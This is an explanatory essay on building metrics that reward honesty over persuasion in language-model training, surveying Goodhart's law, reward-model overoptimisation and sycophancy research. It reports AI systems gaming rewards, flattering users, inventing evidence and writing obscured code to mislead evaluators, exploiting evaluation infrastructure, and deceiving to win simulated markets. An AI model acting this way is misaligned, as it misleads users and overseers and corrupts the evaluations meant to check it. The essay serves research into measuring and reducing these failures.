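# Designing AI metrics that reward honesty and accuracy rather than persuasion

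## What should be rewarded, and why measures fail when they become targets

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are trained using scores that determine which answers become more likely. After training, developers use other scores to help choose which version to release. Many of these scores come from people who read two answers and pick the one they prefer, or from a second model that predicts those choices. Readers often prefer true answers, but not always, so training hard for a high score also teaches the model to please readers in ways that don't make its answers more accurate.

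Designing a better score requires deciding what to count, but any measure of honesty can become unreliable once developers train models on it. A model's score can rise because the model has become more honest or because its answers have become better at looking honest, and developers can't tell which from the score alone. Anyone choosing such a measure has to ask how far models can be optimised for it before the second effect becomes the main reason scores rise.

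### Five properties of an answer

Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are true. Honesty means the model states what it internally treats as true, even if it is false. Calibration means the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it labels 70 per cent certain, about 70 in 100 should be right. Transparency means the model discloses the grounds, doubts, shortcuts and failures behind an answer. Persuasion means changing what the reader believes or approves of, by true means or false ones.

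Suppose someone asks a model to name Kazakhstan's capital. The city was called Astana until 2019, then Nur-Sultan until September 2022, when it became Astana again. The model's training text ends in 2021, so internally it treats Nur-Sultan as the probable answer. Here are five replies it might give.

| Reply | Accurate? | Honest? | Stated confidence | Grounds disclosed? | Likely to convince? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
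| "Yes, Astana" (the user had just suggested it) | Yes | No | None | No | Yes |
| "Nur-Sultan" | No | Yes | None | No | Fairly |
| "Nur-Sultan, about 60 per cent sure" | No | Yes | 60 per cent | No | Less so |
| "Nur-Sultan, going by text that ends in 2021; I have not looked it up" | No | Yes | None | Yes | Less so |
| "Nur-Sultan, as every current atlas confirms" | No | On the name, yes; on the atlases, no | Implied certainty | No, the grounds are invented | Yes |

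The only accurate reply in the table is dishonest. The model agreed with the user even though its own information said otherwise, and the answer happened to be right, so it would get full marks on a test with an answer key. The bare reply "Nur-Sultan" would fail the same test, although it is not deceptive.

Nobody can judge calibration from a single reply. A label of "60 per cent" is right if about 60 in 100 answers with that label turn out true, so one wrong answer is no evidence against it. A model can also be calibrated without being honest. If it attaches "60 per cent" to every answer and is right 60 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, even if internally it rates some of those answers as near certain and others as guesses.

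A reply that gave the right name and pointed to the 2022 decision to restore it would be convincing as well as accurate and honest, so persuasion is not a fault in itself. The problem is the rating, which records that the reader was convinced but not what convinced them.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a large test that scores honesty separately from accuracy, and found that larger models were more accurate on it but not more honest. Most of the leading models of the time did well on existing truthfulness tests but lied readily under pressure. The researchers argue that many tests that claimed to measure honesty actually measured accuracy.

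A developer who wants trustworthy answers has to reward accuracy, honesty, calibration and transparency, and cannot use any one of them as a proxy for the rest. An honest model may be ignorant, and a transparent one may disclose its shortcuts and still take them. Persuasiveness should not be rewarded for its own sake, but this is hard to arrange because it affects almost every rating by a human reader.

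### How a score acts on a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its score depends on how much probability it gave to the token that came next. This rewards resemblance to what people write, including the false things. Developers usually follow pretraining with a shorter round of training on example answers written by people.

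The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Since nobody can pay people to rate every answer that training will generate, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer i to answer j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))), where r_i and r_j are the two answers' rewards. Fitting means adjusting the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The data show which answer a rater chose but not why, so a choice based on facts and a choice based on an assured tone both affect the same number.

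In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is calculated by dividing each answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the new model's answers. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and zero nats means no change.

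Best-of-n sampling uses a reward model without changing the language model's weights, which takes less compute than training. The system draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

A metric can influence a model even if it is never used in training, because scores also affect the final choice of which version to release. A developer who compares twenty candidate versions on benchmarks and user preference tests, then ships the winner, is doing best-of-20 selection on whole models. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, since both take a piece of text and return a goodness score. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other; by his count, citations from one field to the other made up fewer than 10 per cent of the total. He also describes how researchers once trained translation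 and summarisation systems directly on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text, and the systems produced disfluent text that scored well. Anyone who publishes an evaluation of honesty should expect that somebody will eventually train on it, or at least use it to choose models.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A proxy metric is measured in place of the real goal, and it is useful because the two have been correlated in the past. Optimising the proxy can break that correlation, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

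Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and cannot be avoided. A proxy measures the goal with some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. The answers that raters score highest will tend to be truer and more persuasive than average, and their ratings will overstate how true they are.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes a measure into a range where its earlier relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, those that cite three sources may well be more reliable than those that cite none. But if a model is trained on the number of citations, it starts to produce answers with forty, and nobody has checked whether citations and accuracy go together in that range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between extremal and regressional Goodhart to the difference between extrapolation and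 interpolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone pursues a goal by increasing a proxy that doesn't cause it. Suppose a model's answers mislead readers less when they contain "I am not certain", because the model mostly uses the phrase after weighing conflicting evidence. Rewarding the phrase would make the model use it more often without making it weigh evidence more carefully. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who alters students' test scores without improving their learning.

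The adversarial kind of failure requires a second party with its own aims. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which colonial authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, if a model were rewarded for every mistake it reported, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to make small mistakes and report them. In another form, the agent exploits its knowledge of how it will be measured, as when a model answers truthfully only if a question resembles an honesty test.

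In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against using the four names as diagnoses. A falling true score or odd behaviour under test is a symptom that several mechanisms can produce, and telling them apart takes evidence of which mechanism is at work. The distinction matters because a fix for one kind can be useless against another. For example, keeping a model close to its starting point helps if the problem is extrapolation, but does nothing about a rating that partly measured persuasion from the start.

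### The best of 100 answers

In a simple example of the regressional case, a rating is the sum of how true an answer is and how persuasive it is. Truth here is a matter of degree, such as how many of an answer's claims hold up. Across the answers a model might give to one question, truth and persuasiveness vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. We draw 100 answers and keep the one with the highest rating.

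The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The rating has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of 1.41, which puts the winner's rating about 3.5 points above average. To see how much of that is truth, one can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give for this situation: truth receives a share of the excess equal to its share of the variance,

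expected truth = (rating excess) × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(persuasiveness)).

If truth and persuasiveness have equal variances, each accounts for half of the variance in the score. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is then about 1.8 standard deviations truer than average and about 1.8 more persuasive. Selecting from the same 100 answers by a direct measure of truth would have yielded one 2.5 standard deviations truer than average.

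If persuasiveness instead has four times the variance of truth, as it might on a subject where raters cannot check facts but can easily judge style, the rating's standard deviation grows to 2.24 and the winner scores 5.6 points above average. Only a fifth of those points, about 1.1, come from truth, and the other 4.5 come from persuasiveness.

In both cases, the gain in truth is 2.5 times the correlation between rating and truth, which is 0.71 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. A developer can estimate this correlation by having experts check a sample of rated answers. These figures assume, for simplicity, that truth and persuasiveness are independent. If persuasive answers tend to be less true, perhaps because a confident tone replaces the caveats, and the correlation between the two qualities is −0.5 at equal variance, the gain drops from 1.8 to about 1.25. If the correlation is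 +0.5, the gain rises to about 2.2.

Choosing answers by rating increases truth in every version of this example, and drawing more answers increases it further. With equal variances, however, choosing by rating requires about 3,000 answers to match the truth achieved by measuring it directly in 100. The remaining errors in the chosen answer are also written in unusually convincing prose.

Discounting high scores corrects a developer's forecast but doesn't change which answer wins. *Embedded Agency* remarks that regressional Goodhart looks like the easiest kind to beat, because one can "just use Bayes" to apply this discount. A developer who knows the variances will then expect a gain of 1.8 instead of 3.5, but the discounted scores rank the answers in the same order as the raw scores. Only a second signal that depends on truth rather than persuasiveness would change the choice.

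### Paying for the part one can measure

Economists met the same difficulty in employment contracts. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employee who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of whatever the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving out the answers. In the model, a bonus for one task works partly by drawing attention away from the others, because the employee finds effort equally burdensome on every task.

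Their first proposition covers an extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure a contractor's punctuality but not their care, and the job is worth nothing without care. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to do some amount of work and will split it as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, each hour spent on care costs the contractor money, so the contractor takes no care and the job is worth nothing.

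Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI training. An answer has N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The AI being trained behaves as if it maximised a mixture, with weight λ on the evaluation's priorities and 1 − λ on the developer's real ones. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each quality. For a quality the evaluation covers, the index is λ(r/w) + (1 − λ), where r is the weight the evaluation gives it and w is the weight the developer would want. For a quality the evaluation misses, the index is 1 − λ, the lowest value. They prove that a missed quality receives no more effort than it should, and normally less.

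An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose politeness and disclosure of doubts matter equally, but the evaluation covers only politeness, at the right weight. Suppose also that λ is 0.8 and quality grows with the square root of effort. Ideally, effort would be split equally, giving each quality a score of 0.71. But the indices are 1 for politeness and 0.2 for disclosure, and effort is divided in proportion to their squares, so politeness gets 96 per cent of it. Politeness rises to 0.98 and disclosure falls to 0.20, but an evaluation report would show only the rise in politeness.

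Wang and Huang argue that sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth, arises because raters struggle to tell correct but unwelcome answers from wrong but pleasant ones, so the reward gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy. Their explanation illustrates the theory but does not test it. The theory also assumes that qualities compete for a fixed budget of effort, and they may not always do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for tasks that help each other. If work on the measured task makes work on the unmeasured one easier, the case for a strong bonus improves. Clear writing and correct reasoning may be such a pair, but pleasing a user who is wrong and telling that user the truth are not.

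The fixed wage has no exact counterpart in training, because a model learns nothing from the reward about a task that isn't rewarded. The nearest equivalent is to optimize less strongly for the measurable part. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, grouping tasks into jobs by how measurable they are, transfers more easily. It prevents a strong incentive in one job from drawing workers' attention away from the tasks in another. A developer can have the model disclose its doubts in a separate output with its own reward, so that a more pleasing main answer cannot make up for a poor disclosure.

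### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured losses from optimising a rating in practice. If all error were regressional, with well-behaved noise, optimisation would give diminishing returns but never losses.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed. This model's scores counted as the truth, or "gold" reward. The study used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

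With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, two formulas fit the gold reward:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early rise and β the later decline, and each method has its own pair. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 150 samples. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, but that point is an extrapolation. Reaching it would take some 24 million samples, and Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2, where a third of the peak gain would have disappeared. Within that range the formula predicted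 the results well. They chose it using data up to 1,000 samples and predicted the rest in advance.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

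Gao and colleagues interpret α as including the regressional loss and β as mostly extremal loss, which occurs when the reward model fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. Larger reward models had smaller β. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. They calculate that collecting fresh ratings and retraining the reward model k times during optimization adds βd log k to the final gold reward, assuming the coefficients stay constant. This retraining does not change the regressional loss. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping and gave no better gold reward at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

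These results date from 2022 and come from models of the GPT-3 generation. Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curve. Some newer training methods skip the reward model and learn directly from the preference pairs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same decline even without a reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for truth. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the decline with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness of such training, did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

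Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the effect of more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a divergence budget K, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller. They treat optimisation as using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many normally distributed draws, and the expected maximum of n such draws grows like the square root of 2 log n. This accounts for the early rise in the older curves. They tested how the gain depends on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the law fitted closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, although a plain log M did almost as well there). The trend also held when noise flipped a third of the labels.

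In the pure form of the law, 500 times as much preference data raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The divergence a developer can safely allow also grows slowly, with the logarithm of the data.

### When errors have heavy tails

The arithmetic so far assumes normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that value grows, so enormous outliers remain a real possibility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse a measure that equals the goal plus an error. They find only a weak Goodhart effect when the error is normal. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, they find that the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

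The example of the 100 answers shows how this happens. Suppose that one answer in a thousand contains something, such as an invented quotation from an authority, that raises its rating by a huge and erratic amount regardless of how true it is. With 100 draws, such an answer turns up about one time in ten, and the expected gain in truth falls from 1.8 to 1.6. With 1,000 draws, it turns up 63 per cent of the time, and the gain falls to about 0.8. With 10,000, it is almost certain to turn up and win, and the winner is on average no truer than an answer picked at random. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws therefore makes the outcome worse while raising the winner's rating.

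A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. It behaves exactly as before nearly all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score. Such a rare change adds almost nothing to the penalty but greatly raises the average reward, while the true value stays the same. If the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit.

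To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by sampling tens of thousands of texts and searching for token sequences with extremely high scores. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Using the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have added more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by only 0.03. This is reassuring about two small models, but the theorem behind the reassurance also requires independence, which they think real errors violate, and future rewards may have different tails. A bounded score, which cannot exceed a fixed maximum per answer, prevents this particular failure and is an easy precaution for a new honesty metric.

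None of these curves covers a model that works against its own measurement. Gao and colleagues left out this adversarial case because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that their laws might no longer hold once models became more capable. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, on systems that exploited the evaluation's infrastructure or its visible test cases instead of doing the task. They treat these as examples, not as a measure of how common such behaviour is.

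The true, or "gold", reward in the experiments with reward models is also an imperfect measure of honesty, because it came from a larger model that had itself learned from human preferences. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their set-up measures the gap between a proxy and the ratings but not the gap between the ratings and what people actually want. If raters reward persuasion, persuasion raises the gold score too. A developer who stops training when human approval peaks may therefore have already passed the point where the model was most truthful.

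## Check what the present metric rewards: approval, flattery and persuasion

A developer who trains or selects models on approval can measure how much of that approval goes to true answers. Approval here means any score built from people's reactions, such as a choice between two replies, a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day. The audit requires a few hundred rated answers and someone who has not seen the ratings to judge whether each answer is correct.

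Four numbers describe how well approval matches correctness. Correctness is the share of answers that are right, and approval is the share that raters accept as right. The evaluation error rate is the share of raters' verdicts that are wrong in either direction. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept.

The developer needs all four numbers for the model both before and after training on approval. If approval rises while correctness stays flat, the model may just be explaining its right answers better, so that raters reject fewer of them. In that case the error rate falls. But if the false-positive rate rises, the model has become better at getting wrong answers accepted.

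### What raters reward before any optimisation

Existing ratings already show part of what approval pays for. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's own beliefs. Then they fitted a logistic regression:

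P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ))

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. The coefficient αᵢ measures how much raters favour that feature when the others are equal. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward split into one term per feature. It correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

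No single feature changed the probability that raters preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

For some years this was the standard evidence that human feedback teaches flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, have since qualified it. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, yet a count of agreement includes it. Their grader, a language model, first labels whether the user's claim is valid and then rates the reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 examples. They used it on three preference datasets to calculate how much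 more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one. The table gives these gaps in percentage points.

| Dataset and raters | All comparisons | User's factual claim is valid | User's moral or interpersonal claim is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

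In all three datasets the most common result was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, that annotators like agreement and models learn it from them, is too broad. That seems fair for two of the datasets, but visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when someone had behaved badly and wanted to hear otherwise, which is the sort of case where agreement does harm. The raters and their instructions evidently matter as much as the answers, so a developer can infer little about one dataset from the result of another.

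Even a weak preference can do harm, because optimisation amplifies it. By the earlier arithmetic, if agreeableness correlates with the rating at only 0.1, the best-rated of 100 answers is still a quarter of a standard deviation more agreeable than average. A dataset full of valid claims can also reward agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreeing is generally rewarded. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the data to test it.

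Sharma and colleagues did look at what a reward model does with such preferences. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user. The reward model for Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 scored the agreement above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher in 45 per cent of cases. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

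The researchers then drew 4,096 replies per misconception from a model they had told to be sycophantic, and had the reward model pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply it picked was still sycophantic about 75 per cent of the time. A perfect judge choosing from the same replies would have picked a sycophantic one about 25 per cent of the time.

During Claude 2's actual training, some kinds of sycophancy grew during the reinforcement learning stage, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and the example answers probably contributed. Correcting the ratings alone would therefore not have removed the sycophancy.

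### The same raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured all four numbers before and after the training, using real people. They chose two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. It picked an answer and argued for it. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test in its set, which averaged 34 tests.

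The evaluators worked under time limits, as paid raters usually do. For question answering, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. The study sampled 250 questions per task. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, never judged the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

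The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using an ordinary RLHF algorithm, and did not instruct them to mislead anyone. For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on careful human verdicts on the same task and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated the evaluators. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

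| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The researchers calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the later version was not judged on harder ones. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance.

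Carelessness among the evaluators doesn't explain this. Between 71 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the model was trained. On question answering, they used their full three minutes both before and after training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

Training had changed the answers themselves. The untrained model also invented evidence, but its inventions were often irrelevant, and it sometimes started out defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked authoritative. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators gave up reading them and relied on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test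 the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 per cent of the full set.

Wen and colleagues tested whether training itself was at fault by repeating it with true correctness as the reward and having people judge the answers to a random sample of 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the approval-like rewards. On programming, the evaluators also became more confident and better calibrated. These results make the imperfect reward the likely cause.

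Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activations. Other researchers had found that a probe could almost perfectly detect bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. A similar probe did little better than chance on the models trained by ordinary RLHF.

The study used models that were small by later standards, on two tasks with tight time limits. More time or better tools might have protected the evaluators, but the study did not vary either. The order of events still carries over to other settings. The raters were imperfect judges at the start, and training the models on a reward that resembled the raters' judgement made the raters worse at judging. In the programming task, human verdicts correlated with true correctness at 0.49, close to the 0.45 in the earlier worked example, where persuasiveness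 varied four times as much as truth. A developer who had measured this correlation before training would have had some warning.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The same thing happened in a very widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

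The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even a small new signal could have done this, because a reward is a weighted sum and giving more weight to one part leaves less for the others. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

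Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their clicks, preferences and usage with everyone else's. But some of the in-house experts who spend time talking to each new model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it.

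OpenAI shipped the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test could not catch the fault because it used the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks will probably do well in a test that counts them. Among the launch checks, only the experts' impressions were a different kind of evidence, and they were vague and outnumbered.

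By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers test some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes all concern the decision to release a model, and OpenAI did not say in that account how it would weigh user clicks in later rewards.

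### Why users rate flattery highly

The users in OpenAI's trial were not unusual. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 widely used models endorse users' actions. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against the poster in each case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

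Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants tested how sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or didn't. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things.

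Across the experiments, participants also rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. They trusted the sycophantic model more and, in two of the experiments, said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it. Some described it as objective or fair. A developer might record each of these reactions as a sign of success.

Cheng's study compared replies that endorsed the user with replies that disapproved. It had no neutral version because readers tended to take neutral replies as quiet approval, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of being told off. All the participants were also in the United States. Even so, the design exposes a weakness that affects ratings by users more than ratings by crowdworkers. Cheng's participants were rating judgments of themselves, whereas Sharma's crowdworkers were rating corrections of somebody else's misconception.

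The problem grows when the prompt describes the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a set of prompts designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference.

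Without any profile, the models' sycophancy rates ran from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Training an assistant therefore doesn't have to make it as sycophantic as the worst models, and a developer can compare a new model with the best one on the same prompts. The test used artificial users and prompts designed to tempt the models, so the figures don't show how often each model flatters people in ordinary use. It also didn't include the newest models of autumn 2026.

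### Warmth, rubrics and persuasion as targets

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a model can have a pleasant manner without falsely agreeing with users. They took real conversations, rewrote the model's replies in a warmer style meant to keep the same content, and trained five models on the result without using any human ratings.

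The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four question sets, from 4.9 points more on trivia to 8.6 points more on medical questions. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but its regression puts the average increase on plain questions at 7.4. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The warm models mostly matched the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

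Two checks support the view that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Three of the models were also trained the same way on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their results ranged from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too. They suspect that a warm tone and a reluctance to contradict usually go together in human writing, so a model that learns one also learns the other.

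Replacing human raters with a model that grades answers against a written rubric can bring the same problem back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against 20 such rubrics and against 20 that favoured the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the first group and 36.9 per cent in the second. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. They had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and rubrics for randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Checking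 a rubric for sentences like the one on social harmony takes little effort, and developers should do it before training.

Accuracy also suffers when persuasion is the stated goal. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2025, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompting up to 27 per cent. Where these methods raised persuasiveness, they also lowered factual accuracy. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information, as an honest adviser would, but more of it was false.

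In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3 per cent gain in sales came with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. Deception increased because it helped the models win, although nobody had rewarded deception itself and the models had instructions to stay truthful. Simulated audiences may be easier or harder to fool than real ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in real markets.

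### What approval gets right

Approval data still has value. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users know whether an answer addressed their question, whether they could follow it and whether the code ran, and an answer key often covers none of these. In the regression by Sharma and colleagues, raters favored truthfulness as well as agreement. Without approval data, a developer would have trouble learning what people find useful.

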